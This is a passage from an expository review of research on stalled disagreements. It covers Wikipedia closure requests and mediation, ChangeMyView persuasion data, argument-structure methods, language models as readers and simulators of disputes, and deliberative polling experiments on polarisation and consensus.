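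In another four, participants bickered so much that newcomers found the thread hard to join. One closer explained that when one or two people reply to everyone who disagrees with them, the others may have "grown tired of repeating themselves". This is the dialectical fatigue of the formal models, except that the tired side leaves without conceding. A closer who reads the thread can't tell whether those who left changed their minds or only stopped arguing.

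The remaining 18 requests contained no such comments. The researchers suspected that outsiders had taken too little interest, since most participants in even the long threads were already involved. The interviews support this. Closers said they passed over questions that seemed too minor, and six of the ten mentioned subjects they knew too little about. Six also described threads that were too complicated, including one closer who "couldn't make heads or tails of it". Others avoided disputes between powerful factions, and one said opponents had held such a closure against them when they later applied for a position on the site.

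Closing a dispute can take a lot of work. Zhang later asked frequent closers to try a tool for summarising a thread in stages. One spent more than two and a half hours using it on a 78-comment thread and then wrote an 80-word closing statement. Few editors do this work. Only 759 closed any of the requests in the study, more than half of those closed just one, and a single account closed 352.

Many of these disputes therefore stalled because nobody was willing to decide them, a cause that the theories of agreement leave out. Ines and Tom have a chair who can rule on the library fine after an evening of repetition. If they were Wikipedia editors, the same argument might go stale because no stranger wanted to read it. Shorter or better organised threads might make strangers more willing to read and decide a dispute, even if they persuaded nobody, which is one reason for interest in AI summaries.

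The researchers also trained a model to predict which requests would go stale, from 61 features such as the number of comments, the participants' experience and the frequency of hostile words. Given the whole discussion, it was right 75.3% of the time, only about eight percentage points better than always guessing that a request would not go stale (67.2%). Its accuracy was already above 70% one week after a request opened.

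The size and shape of the discussion predicted the outcome best, with 73.3% accuracy alone. Stale requests tended to have longer chains of replies, while closed ones tended to have more participants and more experienced participants, though all these correlations were weak. The length and tone of the opening statement predicted the outcome no better than guessing, even though problems with the opener were the most common complaint in the threads. The model may have failed to detect these problems because it measured tone by counting words from fixed lists. For example, "What should we do about the introduction?" is vague but contains no hostile or emotional words.

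None of this establishes what causes a request to go stale. Closers know why they skip a thread, but not whether they would have closed it if the opening question had been clearer. Experienced participants might help get a request closed, or they might prefer to join requests that someone was going to close anyway. To find out, Wikipedia would have to invite experienced editors to a random selection of requests and compare these with the rest.

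### Disputes that go to mediation

In *I Beg to Differ*, De Kock and Vlachos (2021) asked whether the language of a talk page discussion can be used to predict whether it will end in a request for mediation. Editors can put a warning on an article whose accuracy or neutrality they dispute. The researchers searched for these warnings and found 7,425 related discussions, which they called WikiDisputes. They then searched the archive of the Dispute Resolution Noticeboard and found 201 more that had gone to mediation. Since the two groups come from different sources, these numbers don't show what share of disputes escalate.

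De Kock and Vlachos used escalation as a sign that a discussion had been unconstructive, but they acknowledge that a dispute may go unresolved without escalating. When they read 35 discussions and judged which had been constructive, their judgements matched the escalation labels in 25. Many escalated disputes also ended well. Moderators marked 386 of the archived mediations as a success or a failure, and 237 of these were successes.

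The escalated disputes were longer, with a median of 16 turns against 11 for the rest. A model could have used length alone to predict escalation, so De Kock and Vlachos matched each escalated dispute with up to ten non-escalated ones of the same length. They had already excluded discussions of more than 50 turns because these were often flame wars. The matching makes the comparison of language fairer, but the exclusion removes some of the longest stalled arguments, which a study of stalling would most want to include.

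Each model's score was the share of the disputes it flagged that had escalated, averaged over stricter and looser settings. Random guessing scored 0.12 and a perfect model would score 1.

| What the model used | Score |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.12 |
| Toxicity of the comments | 0.14 |
| Which words appeared | 0.21 |
| Markers of politeness and collaboration | 0.26 |
| The same markers and how they changed | 0.28 |
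| A neural network that read the discussion turn by turn | 0.37 |
| The same network with editors' notes on their edits | 0.40 |

Rudeness was a poor predictor, since the toxicity score did barely better than guessing. Even the best model would have raised many false alarms, and it did worse when given only the first half of a discussion, which is when a warning would be most useful.

For the fifth row, De Kock and Vlachos tested whether changes in tone matter. For each marker, such as words that express uncertainty, they calculated its average over the discussion and the slope of a straight line fitted to its values across the turns. A discussion that starts politely and ends rudely has the same average politeness as one that does the opposite, and only the slope distinguishes them. Adding slopes improved the score most for politeness markers, from 0.23 to 0.28. But they did not test slopes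 on their own, and the gain for politeness almost vanished on a second measure of accuracy. The test data also contained only 46 escalated disputes, so small differences between scores are uncertain.

Disputes were also more likely to escalate when people said "you" a lot, and less likely to when they hedged. Citing Wikipedia's policies went with escalation too, which De Kock and Vlachos connect with an unwillingness to compromise. Yet the word most strongly associated with staying out of mediation was "NPOV", the abbreviation for Wikipedia's neutrality policy. This may be a side effect of the data collection. De Kock and Vlachos found the disputes that didn't escalate by searching for warnings about accuracy and neutrality, so you would expect the participants to mention neutrality often.

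### Edit wars

Editors also argue by changing the article, which is why their notes on their edits improved the predictions. In an edit war, editors repeatedly undo each other's changes, so the article records the loop even if nobody writes on the talk page. In *Dynamics of Conflicts in Wikipedia*, Yasseri, Sumi and colleagues (2012) compared controversial articles with peaceful ones and found that conflict came in bursts and that a small number of editors did most of the fighting.

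They distinguished three long-term patterns. Some articles eventually reached a consensus, some reached a series of temporary ones with new fights in between, and some never settled. A quiet article may therefore be between edit wars, and finding out can take years of its edit history. The edits also don't show whether an edit war ended because the editors compromised or because they were exhausted.

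### Which moves go with escalation

*How to disagree well* (de Kock, Stafford and Vlachos, 2022) examines what people do within an argument. An experienced annotator labeled every turn in 213 of these disputes, about half of them escalated. The resulting dataset, WikiTactics, has 3,865 turns. Some labels describe attempts to cooperate, such as asking a question, suggesting a compromise or conceding. The others describe rebuttals, which the paper ranks from worst to best using a scale adapted from a Paul Graham essay that Wikipedia recommends to its editors. The examples below show what each level might look like in the library dispute.

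| Level | Rebuttal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Name-calling or hostility | "You're a snob, Tom." |
| 1 | Attack on the credibility of a person or argument | "That's ridiculous." |
| 2 | Change of subject | "Nobody consulted the staff last time." |
| 3 | Policing the discussion | "You've said that already." |
| 4 | Bare statement of a position, or a repeated argument | "As I said, fines bring books back." |
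| 5 | Counterargument that doesn't address the other side's reason | "Fines are fair to punctual borrowers." |
| 6 | Refutation | "Most late books come back after the first email." |
| 7 | Refutation of the central point | "When we suspended fines, books came back just as fast." |

Disputes with a higher average level on Graham's ranking were less likely to escalate, as the ranking would suggest, but the correlation was only −0.19, where −1 would be a perfect relationship. It is also unclear which came first, since insults may drive people to mediation, or people may start insulting each other because they see that the dispute isn't getting resolved.

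The most common pair of labels on a single turn was an attack on credibility with a counterargument, followed by an attack on credibility with a repeated argument. Both pairs occurred somewhat more often than chance would predict. Questions and personal attacks shared a turn only about an eighth as often as chance would predict. An editor who repeats an argument is thus quite likely to add that the other side is being unreasonable, and unlikely to ask what would change their mind.

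De Kock and colleagues found that half of the disputes with a personal attack recovered. They counted a dispute as recovered if someone later made a rebuttal at level 5 or above and nobody made another attack. The recovery rate was 59% for disputes that stayed out of mediation and 44% for those that went to it. Only about a quarter of attacks drew an immediate attack in reply. "Attack" is a broad term here that includes calling an argument ridiculous, and labels for attacks on credibility outnumbered those for name-calling by 575 to 65.

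Recoveries like these are a problem for software that warns moderators of trouble. Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026), in *Wait! There's a Way Out*, asked nine volunteers to read conversations from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView one comment at a time and raise an alarm if they expected a personal attack. In their second round, the volunteers raised false alarms in 16% of the conversations that stayed civil, compared with 36% for the best existing model. The volunteers were better at recognising tense moments that would pass. A model can't learn this from the standard Wikipedia dataset for the task, because its creators removed conversations with rude comments before the final turn, which left few recoveries.

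De Kock and colleagues also looked for mirroring, in which people adjust to the behaviour around them. In 57% of cases, a person's average level in a dispute differed from their usual level in the same direction as the other participants' did. Chance alone would produce about 50%, so the effect is small, and only the 66 people who took part in more than one dispute could be included. Some topics may also make everyone behave worse, which would look like mirroring even if nobody was responding to anybody else.

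The top level of the ranking refers to the "central point", which in a long thread could mean either the question that started the dispute or the main claim of the comment being answered. De Kock and colleagues chose the second meaning, so the central point can change with each comment. If Ines answers Tom's complaint about the staff by showing that they did discuss the rules in March, her reply could earn the highest level even though it has nothing to do with fines. A dispute can therefore have a high average level and still make no progress on its original question, and the labels don't show how often this happens.

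### Language models as readers and imitators

Language models can now label such records much more cheaply than people can, but this has not made escalation much easier to predict. Zhou, Farag and Vlachos (2024), in *An LLM Feature-based Framework for Dialogue Constructiveness Assessment*, used GPT-4 to label the 213 WikiTactics disputes for tactics, tone and quality of argument. They measured how often a model rated a dispute that escalated as more likely to escalate than one that did not, which would be 50% by chance. Their best model scored 71%, as did one that used only counts of polite and collaborative language. GPT-4o, asked directly and given no examples, scored 64%. Newer models might do better.

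The same method reached 92% on another kind of Wikipedia discussion, in which editors argue over whether to delete an article. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, tested a more recent model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on complete deletion discussions with the announced result removed, asking whether a proposed outcome was the true one. The model was right 97% of the time, compared with 68% on ChangeMyView, where the question was whether a reply had changed the original poster's view.

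The two tasks differ in several ways, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the gap has a plausible explanation. Administrators usually follow the majority in a deletion discussion, and a reader can see which side most editors took. It is much harder to tell whether someone has changed their mind, even from the whole conversation, and a better model still couldn't detect a change that the text doesn't show.

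Researchers might hope to get around these limits by simulating disputes with AI editors and varying one thing at a time, such as the clarity of the opening question. *Wiki-Talkie* (Fucci, Bacciu and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely models imitate real editors. It gave four models the beginnings of real talk page discussions in five languages and had them write the next comment. The models wrote fewer negative replies than people did, and more often requested changes or promised to make them. Showing them earlier comments by the editor they were imitating helped, but they remained less confrontational than real editors. A Wikipedia simulated with these models would probably have too few stalls, because its editors would give way more readily than real ones.

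## Records of persuasion and repetition on debate forums

Wikipedia's archives can show that someone closed a dispute, but seldom that anyone changed their mind. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, users are asked to say when they have changed theirs. A user posts a view that they accept may be wrong, with at least 500 characters of reasons, and other users, known as challengers, argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster responds with a delta (Δ) and explains how. A delta can mark anything from a partial concession to a complete reversal, so it indicates convergence but not necessarily agreement. Posters volunteer to hear objections, so an argument that stalls here would probably have stalled elsewhere.

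### Which replies change a view

*Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) studied 18,363 discussions from January 2013 to May 2015. Even on this forum, in about 70% of the discussions with at least ten replies from challengers and one from the poster, the poster kept their view and awarded no delta. The figure depends heavily on which discussions researchers select. *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (Dambanemuya, Romero and Horvát, 2023) analysed 3,051 discussions from the same period and found that 57% of posters changed their view.

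Where at least ten people challenged a post, the first two were three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth. First-time challengers also did better when they arrived early, so the advantage isn't due only to experienced challengers, who may see new posts sooner. Posts with more challengers were more likely to end in a delta, though each additional challenger raised the likelihood by less. The increase probably came more from a wider range of arguments than from pressure of numbers, because several challengers pursuing the same line of argument succeeded less often than one challenger alone.

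To study wording, Tan and colleagues paired each successful challenger with an unsuccessful one from the same discussion whose first reply used similar words. The successful replies tended to be longer and calmer and to contain more links. The best predictor was vocabulary overlap with the original post. Successful replies shared a smaller proportion of their content words, such as "fine" or "borrower", with the post, but a larger proportion of their connecting words, such as "the" and "of". The difference in content words remained when the researchers cut the longer reply in each pair to the length of the shorter. Measures of shared vocabulary predicted the successful reply in 65.1% of new pairs, compared with 59.6% for a model that used only the reply's words.

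This fits the idea that people change their minds when they hear something they hadn't considered. But someone can use new words without giving a new reason. When Ines tells Tom about the mother who owed £14, she makes the same argument in different words. Tan and colleagues measured style and left the study of reasoning for later work.

### Does length kill persuasion?

Some back-and-forth with the poster was associated with a better chance of a delta, but only up to a point. About 1 in 3,000 challengers who wrote five replies in such an exchange succeeded, and none of the 129 who wrote six or more did. The same kind of decline can appear even when posters don't become more resistant as an argument goes on, so these figures don't show that challengers hurt their own chances by continuing to reply, and Tan and colleagues don't claim otherwise.

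Suppose 100 people post their views. Forty of them can be moved, and each of these has a 50% chance of changing their mind in any round. The other 60 will never change their minds. The last column below gives the resolution rate per round, which is the share of disputes open at the start of a round that end during it. Fractions of a person are averages over many such groups.

| Round | Still unmoved at the start | Of these, can be moved | Change their mind | Resolution rate |
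|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 40 | 20 | 20% |
| 2 | 80 | 20 | 10 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 70 | 10 | 5 | 7.1% |
| 4 | 65 | 5 | 2.5 | 3.8% |
| 5 | 62.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 2% |

The rate of persuasion falls by nine tenths, yet a poster who can be persuaded is just as easy to persuade in the fifth round as in the first. Fewer such posters remain because the others have already changed their minds and left. The length of the argument does no harm in this case, and a forum that allowed only one round would lose almost half of the changes of mind that five rounds produce.

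Suppose instead that all 100 posters start out equally open and then harden, so that each has a 20% chance of changing their mind in the first round, 12.5% in the second, and so on down to 2%. The forum would record the same number of deltas in each round as it would under sorting, so counting deltas can't show which of the two happened.

The real figures don't match either story neatly. On ChangeMyView, the success rate rose before it fell, which could not happen if each poster had a fixed chance of being persuaded in each round. The rise may occur because posters are more likely to keep talking to challengers who interest them. Tan and colleagues also grouped exchanges by their final length, so a challenger who gave up after two replies counts only among the two-reply exchanges. A true resolution rate for the second round would include everyone who reached it.

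The drop at the end is also suspiciously steep. Thousands of exchanges had exactly five challenger replies, but only 129 had more. The data may have left out comments below the tenth level of a thread. That would remove a challenger's sixth reply and the automatic message that confirms a delta for the fifth, since both sit at the eleventh level. This explanation is a guess, but it is a reason not to put much weight on the figure of 1 in 3,000.

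Separating sorting from hardening would be easier if researchers could tell in advance who can be persuaded, but so far they can't. Annotators saw two original posts, one by a person who later changed their view and one by a person who didn't, and did no better than chance at picking the person who changed. A trained model scored 0.54 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

An experiment could settle the matter without identifying anyone. Researchers would give randomly chosen posters the same five self-contained replies, with the strongest first for half of them and last for the other half. If nobody hardens, both groups should end with the same number of changed minds, because each reply works equally well in any position. If people harden, the strongest reply should persuade fewer people when it comes last, so that group should end with fewer changed minds. Researchers could also ask posters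 to rate their confidence privately after every reply, since hardening should raise the confidence of people who have not been persuaded. The existing archive allows a weaker test. Its 18,363 discussions came from 12,351 posters, so some people posted more than once, and researchers could check whether the same people resist persuasion from the first reply each time. That check would be imperfect, because someone might be open to persuasion about taxes but not about religion.

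The two explanations lead to the same decision about whether a challenger should write a sixth reply. In the example, only 2% of the posters who remain after five rounds can still be persuaded. The explanations differ on whether the first five replies did any harm.

### How much of a discussion is repetition

New material is associated with successful persuasion, but much of what people say about a topic is not new. Key point analysis measures this by matching many arguments to a few short statements. For *From Arguments to Key Points* (2020), an expert wrote key points for each side of each topic without seeing the arguments, and annotators then matched the arguments to them. The key points covered 72.5% of the arguments. Another 22.8% were ambiguous, meaning that fewer than 60% of the annotators agreed on any single key point. The sixth and seventh points on each side added little coverage,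 so about seven seem to be enough. Bar-Haim, Kantor and colleagues then automated the writing of key points in *Quantitative Argument Summarization and Beyond* (2020), with results comparable to an expert's.

These figures show how few ideas people raise on a topic, not how often disputants repeat themselves. Paid contributors wrote the arguments separately, so they weren't answering or ignoring one another. The coverage figure may also be too high. Shi and Cocarascu checked such data and found that only 68% of matched arguments share the reasoning of their key point. If the same is true here, the key points cover only about half of the arguments.

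*An Empirical Analysis of Diversity in Argument Summarization* (2024) notes that one earlier method discarded arguments that matched no key point, which may hide minority opinions. Someone trying to end a stall might want to read those arguments, since they are the most likely to be new to the other side. Many will be disappointing, though, because the arguments without a key point in the 2020 dataset also tended to be shorter and of lower quality.

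Longer threads do not reliably contain more varied arguments. *ArguSense* (Irani, Faloutsos and Esterling, 2024) examined discussions of genetically modified crops in four Reddit communities about farming and gardening. It scored each thread on the diversity of its arguments and the amount of arguing in it, and longer threads did not score higher. Only 27% of the posts contained an argument, meaning a claim with at least one reason.

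*A Discourse Analysis Framework for Legislative and Social Media Debates* (Irani, Park and colleagues, 2025) used similar methods to compare Reddit threads with a more formal setting, US congressional hearings. Arguments became steadily more diverse as hearings went on. On Reddit they became slightly less diverse, and their diversity fluctuated up to six times as much. Hearings have a chair and invited witnesses, which might explain the difference. But the software detected arguments with 89% accuracy in formally structured text and only 76% in informal text, so some of the fluctuation on Reddit may come from detection errors.

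Clayton (2026), in *Graphical Summarisation of Argumentative Text*, describes how repetition arises in the comments below newspaper articles when many people take part and some don't read everything before they write. In a thread about controlling a virus, two readers replied to the same comment, both pointing out that border controls miss people who are still incubating the infection. This kind of repetition occurs across the branches of a thread and can happen without anyone being stubborn.

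Further down a single branch, the argument may drift instead. One person supports a claim with a premise, the next attacks the premise, and soon they are discussing premises far removed from the original topic. In one of Clayton's examples, a commenter says Britain doesn't need a new aircraft carrier because it doesn't need to project military power overseas. The next commenter disputes the second claim, and a third blames past military adventures for the world's instability. Drift can be useful if the first commenter would accept the carrier after losing the argument about military power, because the commenters have then found a crux. But someone still has to bring the discussion back to the carrier. Clayton offers these as illustrations and doesn't count how often either pattern occurs.

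Themes can also return over months. Santagiustina and Warglien (2021), in *The Unfolding Structure of Arguments in Online Debates*, collected nine million tweets about a no-deal Brexit, posted between February 2019 and May 2020, and extracted about 36,000 claims about the effects of no deal. Declared supporters of Leave and Remain alternated in setting the topics, often switching after a political event. Warnings of economic damage tended to surge again when Remain supporters led, and mockery of the slow negotiations tended to return when Leave supporters led.

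People can return to a topic with new evidence rather than repeat an old argument. In August 2019, for example, someone leaked Yellowhammer, the British government's plan for leaving the EU without a deal. A warning about shortages that cited the leak would contain evidence that nobody outside government had a month earlier, but a count of topics would not distinguish it from the older warnings.

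### Arguments that nobody answers

Some arguments neither persuade anyone nor come up again, because nobody replies to them. In *Who has the last word?*, Boschi, Young and colleagues (2021) used attack graphs to work out which comments in 1,511 Kialo discussions still stand once every reply is counted. Kialo is a debating site where users label each reply as for or against the comment above it. Since each comment replies to only one other, the calculation can start at the ends of the branches and work upwards. A comment without replies stands by default, while one with replies stands only if all the replies against it fall and all the replies in its favour stand.

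Suppose Tom writes that fines bring books back, Ines objects that the reminder emails do that, and Tom objects that some borrowers never read their email. If they stop there, Tom's second comment stands, so Ines's comment falls and Tom's first is restored. If Ines adds that the library also sends text messages, Tom's second comment falls, hers stands again and his first falls. Tom therefore wins if Ines stops replying before she posts that answer. Boschi and colleagues call a comment that stands "justified", but they stress that such a comment is not necessarily true and only lacks a successful rebuttal so far.

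In their model, which ignores what the comments say, a comment is more likely to stand the fewer replies it has. A reply leaves the comment above it standing if it is a supporting reply that stands or an opposing reply that falls. Let *p* be the chance that a reply stands, and suppose that half of all replies are supportive, which is roughly the case in most Kialo discussions. The chance that a reply does no damage is then ½*p* + ½(1 − *p*), which is ½ whatever the value of *p*. A comment with *k* replies therefore stands with probability (½)^*k*, which is 100% with no replies, 50% with one, and 12.5% with three.

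Similarly, in the real discussions, the comments that stood were concentrated where the unanswered ones were. Comments deep in a discussion attracted fewer replies and were more likely to stand, and Boschi and colleagues suggest that tired users may be one reason. They also tried leaving unanswered comments out of the count, but these comments still had an influence because they determine which of the comments above them stand.

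The rule about supporters is debatable too. If a friend backs Tom up with a bad argument and Ines refutes it, Tom's own comment counts as defeated. Boschi and colleagues chose this strict rule deliberately, so that only well-defended comments survive. Someone studying stalls would also need to know how many people read a comment and had the chance to answer it, which the graph doesn't show. A point that 500 opponents read and didn't answer is stronger than one at the bottom of an abandoned thread, but both count the same in the graph.

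### Arguing for an audience

It is odd that people keep arguing when long exchanges so rarely end in a delta and having the last word proves so little. Marc Angenot, a historian of ideas who has written about "dialogues of the deaf", suggests that they want to justify themselves before a real or imagined audience, and doubts that they are mainly trying to convert each other.

ChangeMyView provides some support for this. In discussions where the poster changed their view, Dambanemuya and colleagues counted an average of 58 replies before a delta and 34 after it. People kept arguing after the discussion had achieved its stated purpose, at least in part. The extra replies don't show why, since some people may not have noticed the delta or may have wanted to change the rest of the poster's view.

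The records do show that comments can persuade people other than the original poster. Original posters gave deltas to 3,098 comments, and other challengers gave deltas to a further 776, about one in five of the successful comments. These counts leave out readers who never write anything, so the true share could be higher.

On less orderly sites, the audience may hear from only a few people. Berriche (2024), in *Tu crois que c'est vrai?*, a French thesis on how social media users respond to false news, found that some users step in to object or correct, but that this rarely led to real deliberation. More often, a few very active users argued without listening to each other.

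Repetition makes more sense if you are arguing to persuade onlookers, since someone who has just arrived hasn't heard your best point. An exchange that tells its two participants nothing new can still inform everyone else. Conceding is also harder in front of an audience. A researcher couldn't tell from the posts alone whether such an argument worked, and would have to survey readers before and after.

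### How language models judge the same arguments

Language models can read far more of these threads than people can, and they have become fairly good at finding the arguments. Irani, Park and colleagues trained models that scored 80 to 86 out of 100 on F1 for detecting arguments, and 71 to 78 for identifying which side an argument takes. In *ARGUS*, Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognise stories in ChangeMyView posts and comments, along with features such as suspense. These classifiers consistently beat large language models that had seen no examples, so training still matters. Recognising stories is partly a matter of taste, since the seven people who labelled the data agreed only moderately about what counts as one.

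Models are much worse at judging whether an argument will persuade. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight models on 3,016 pairs of ChangeMyView replies, where one reply in each pair had won a delta and the other had not. The models saw one reply at a time and judged whether it would change the poster's view. They were right between 54% and 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and GPT-5.5 did best. Their scores on Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.079 to 0.178.

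Low scores don't prove that the models understand persuasion less well than a human onlooker would. Whether a reply succeeds depends partly on the poster, about whom the reader knows almost nothing, and people did no better than chance when they tried to identify posters whose minds could be changed. The direction of the models' errors is more informative than their scores. Posters were more likely to reward replies whose vocabulary differed from their own, as Tan and colleagues had found, while the models favored replies that stayed close to the post. The models also gave more weight to credentials and personal experience than posters did. Replies that relied purely on emotion, which made up just 1% of the sample, persuaded 42% of posters but only 24% of models. The models agreed with one another considerably more than with the posters, so they seem to share a bias.

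The models' answers also depended on the role they played. Chen and colleagues first told each model to imagine being the poster, then asked it to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer. Every model was harder to persuade as an observer. As the poster, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite wrongly reported a change of mind in 37.6% of its judgements and missed a real one in 8.0%. As an observer, it wrongly reported a change in 8.6% and missed a real one in 38.2%. Its total number of errors hardly changed, but most were now missed changes of mind instead of false ones. A researcher who used this model to simulate a dispute could therefore make the dispute look easy to resolve or almost hopeless by changing the model's role.

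## Experiments with groups of people who deliberate

Experimenters can test whether different rules or participants would change how an argument ends. They assign people to discussions that differ in these ways, and privately ask each person's opinion before and after. Archives of real arguments can't show the effect of such changes, because the people in them chose which disputes to join.

### Questions with a right answer

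In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to check the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on the back? Most people choose E and 4, or only E. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but no letter behind the 4 could. When David Moshman and Molly Geil gave students this puzzle in 1998, 9% of those who worked alone solved it, compared with 75% of the groups of five or six.

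Psychologists call this pattern "truth wins". One person with the right answer can persuade a group in which everybody else is wrong, because the others can check the reasoning. Patrick Laughlin, who studied such groups for decades, found that when the answer is harder to demonstrate, as with the meaning of a rare word, a correct member usually needs the support of a second correct member.

Nobody can demonstrate an estimate in this way, but discussion can still improve it. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, asked 5,180 people at a public event eight questions, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. Everyone first answered alone. Groups of five then discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer, and afterwards everyone answered all eight alone again. The average of four groups' answers had 49.2% less error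 than the average of 1,400 individuals' first answers.

Averaging cancels errors in different directions, but not an error that everyone shares. Discussion reduced the shared error, since the groups' answers were less biased than the averages of their members' first answers. It also made answers more alike within each group and more different between groups, but averaging several groups cancelled much of the difference between them. A single group's answer was no more accurate than the average of five people who hadn't talked, so most of the benefit depends on averaging the answers of several groups that talk separately.

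A second chance to think doesn't explain the improvement. On the four questions that nobody discussed, the error of the average answer fell by less than 3% the second time. Navajas and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 100 people in a laboratory and asked how their groups had reached agreement. Participants gave "We shared arguments and reasoned together" an average of 7.7 out of 10, higher than following the most confident member or averaging. These self-reports may be too flattering, but the groups at the public event also did better than seven simple formulas for combining their members' first answers. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites such findings in connection with its panels of three or four people who judge debates between AI models.

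### Moral questions

People can't look up the answer to a moral question, so researchers can measure only whether they agree and whether their views change. For *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (2019), Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues read moral scenarios to 3,288 people at an event in Buenos Aires and 582 at another in Vancouver. In one scenario, parents hiding from soldiers smother their crying baby to save the rest of the family. Participants rated how acceptable the action was from 0 to 10, and how confident they were in that rating. They then had two minutes in groups of three to agree on a rating, or to write an X if they couldn't. The speakers told them that agreeing brought no advantage.

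Groups were less likely to agree the further apart their members' first ratings were. They were more likely to agree if the members with the highest and lowest ratings had little confidence and the middle member was very confident. Navajas and colleagues call such middle members "confident grays". They are not especially rare, since 29.4% of the people who gave a rating of 5 put their confidence at 8 or higher. The middle member's first rating also had the most influence on the group's rating, and its influence was greater if that member was confident.

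Navajas and colleagues found that groups with ratings such as 0, 5 and 10 tended to agree more easily than groups with ratings such as 0, 9 and 10, though the difference was slight in the larger experiment. If groups reached agreement by majority pressure, the second kind should agree more easily, because two of its members nearly agree already. The researchers conclude that the middle member acts as a mediator. The private ratings afterwards, which they collected only in Buenos Aires, support this. In groups that agreed, an outer member's final rating was about a third of a point higher for each point higher the opposite member had started. Groups that failed to agree showed no such link.

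However, the researchers did not record what anyone said, and they measured confidence instead of assigning it. The middle figure is also an obvious compromise, so a group might adopt it even if the person who held it persuaded nobody. The link with confidence is better evidence of mediation, but confident moderates may differ from hesitant ones in other ways, such as having thought longer about the question. Training some moderates to argue confidently for both sides would be a stronger test.

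Discussion did not generally make people more moderate. A group's average rating became more extreme in 41.1% of the discussions and less extreme in 42.5%. Moves towards the middle were somewhat larger, averaging 1.49 points, compared with 1.11 for moves towards the extremes.

### Like-minded groups and mixed ones

Discussion can also entrench a disagreement through group polarisation, in which the members of a group end up with a more extreme version of the view they already leaned towards. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, brought together 63 citizens of Colorado. Groups from mostly liberal Boulder and groups from mostly conservative Colorado Springs separately discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives more conservative.

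People in such a group hear many arguments for their side and few against it, and they may also want to fit in. If Ines discussed fines only with members who also wanted to scrap them, she would probably hear three new reasons to scrap them and none to keep them. Those reasons, and any wish to fit in, would make her more certain when she returned to Tom, even though no one had been unreasonable.

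A deliberative poll called America in One Room produced the opposite result. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports that 526 registered voters from across the United States met in Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. They discussed 47 policy proposals in groups of about 13 and questioned panels of experts who disagreed with one another. Republicans and Democrats started out deeply divided on 26 of the proposals. By the end of the weekend, the two parties' average positions were closer on 22 of these, and the change was statistically significant on 19. Positions hardly changed in a control group of 844 voters who answered the same questions without attending.

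The table gives average support for five of the proposals on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.1 → 4.7 | 3.8 → 2.3 |
| Keep protecting people brought to the US illegally as children | 8.7 → 9.3 | 4.6 → 6.1 | 4.1 → 3.1 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.3 → 6.3 | 3.3 → 2.6 | 5.1 → 3.8 |
| Give every newborn a government bond | 6.8 → 3.5 | 2.7 → 1.4 | 4.1 → 2.2 |
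| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.9 | 3.5 → 3.0 | 4.6 → 5.0 |

On all five, the two parties moved in the same direction. The gap narrowed on the first four because the party that had initially leaned against the shift moved further, and it widened on the last. Both parties seem to have responded to arguments for or against a proposal rather than split the difference, and the party that had heard fewer of those arguments before had more to learn. Fishkin and colleagues expected something like this, since they think partisans usually form their views without hearing the other side's case.

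People who had started at 0 or 10 moved inwards on all 26 proposals. That was the only direction they could move in, but they also moved significantly more than controls who had started at the same extremes. Participants also felt warmer towards the other party, with Democrats' ratings of Republicans rising by 13 points on a thermometer scale and Republicans' ratings of Democrats by 14.

Like America in One Room, other deliberative polls have generally avoided group polarisation. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022) compared each small group's views on each issue before and after discussion in 21 deliberative polls, a total of 2,601 comparisons. They found no strong or regular tendency for groups to become more extreme, and a faint tendency towards moderation.

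### Which part of the design matters

The weekend in Dallas differed from the Colorado study in several ways. Its groups were politically mixed. Participants received briefing materials that experts with opposing views had checked, and trained moderators made sure the groups heard the arguments on both sides. Nobody asked the groups for a verdict, whereas the Colorado groups tried to reach one. Comparing the two events can't show which of these differences mattered, so researchers have tried varying them one at a time.

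In *Deliberation within and across Enclaves*, Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2013) recruited 207 people in south-west Finland with clear views for or against immigration and put them into like-minded or mixed groups of about eight. The groups differed only in membership. Each had a briefing, a moderator and written rules that called for respect, reasons and openness, and met for about four hours. On a 14-point scale, opponents of immigration in mixed groups became 1.8 points more favourable. Opponents in like-minded groups became 0.67 points more favourable, although group polarisation should have made them less favourable. Supporters in like-minded groups became slightly more favourable still, and supporters in mixed groups did not change.

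So a like-minded group doesn't have to become more extreme if it has a briefing, rules and a moderator. But the result for opponents comes from only five like-minded groups, and the strongest opponents had tended not to attend.

In *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* (2019), Strandberg, Himmelroos and Grönlund varied the rules of discussion instead. They sorted people by their attitude to a linguistic minority and randomly assigned them to like-minded discussions with or without deliberative norms. Only the groups without these norms became more extreme. *Samtal om svenskan*, a study of 187 people by Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues, also found that rules and a moderator counteract polarisation. The two papers share three authors and a topic and may describe the same experiment, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

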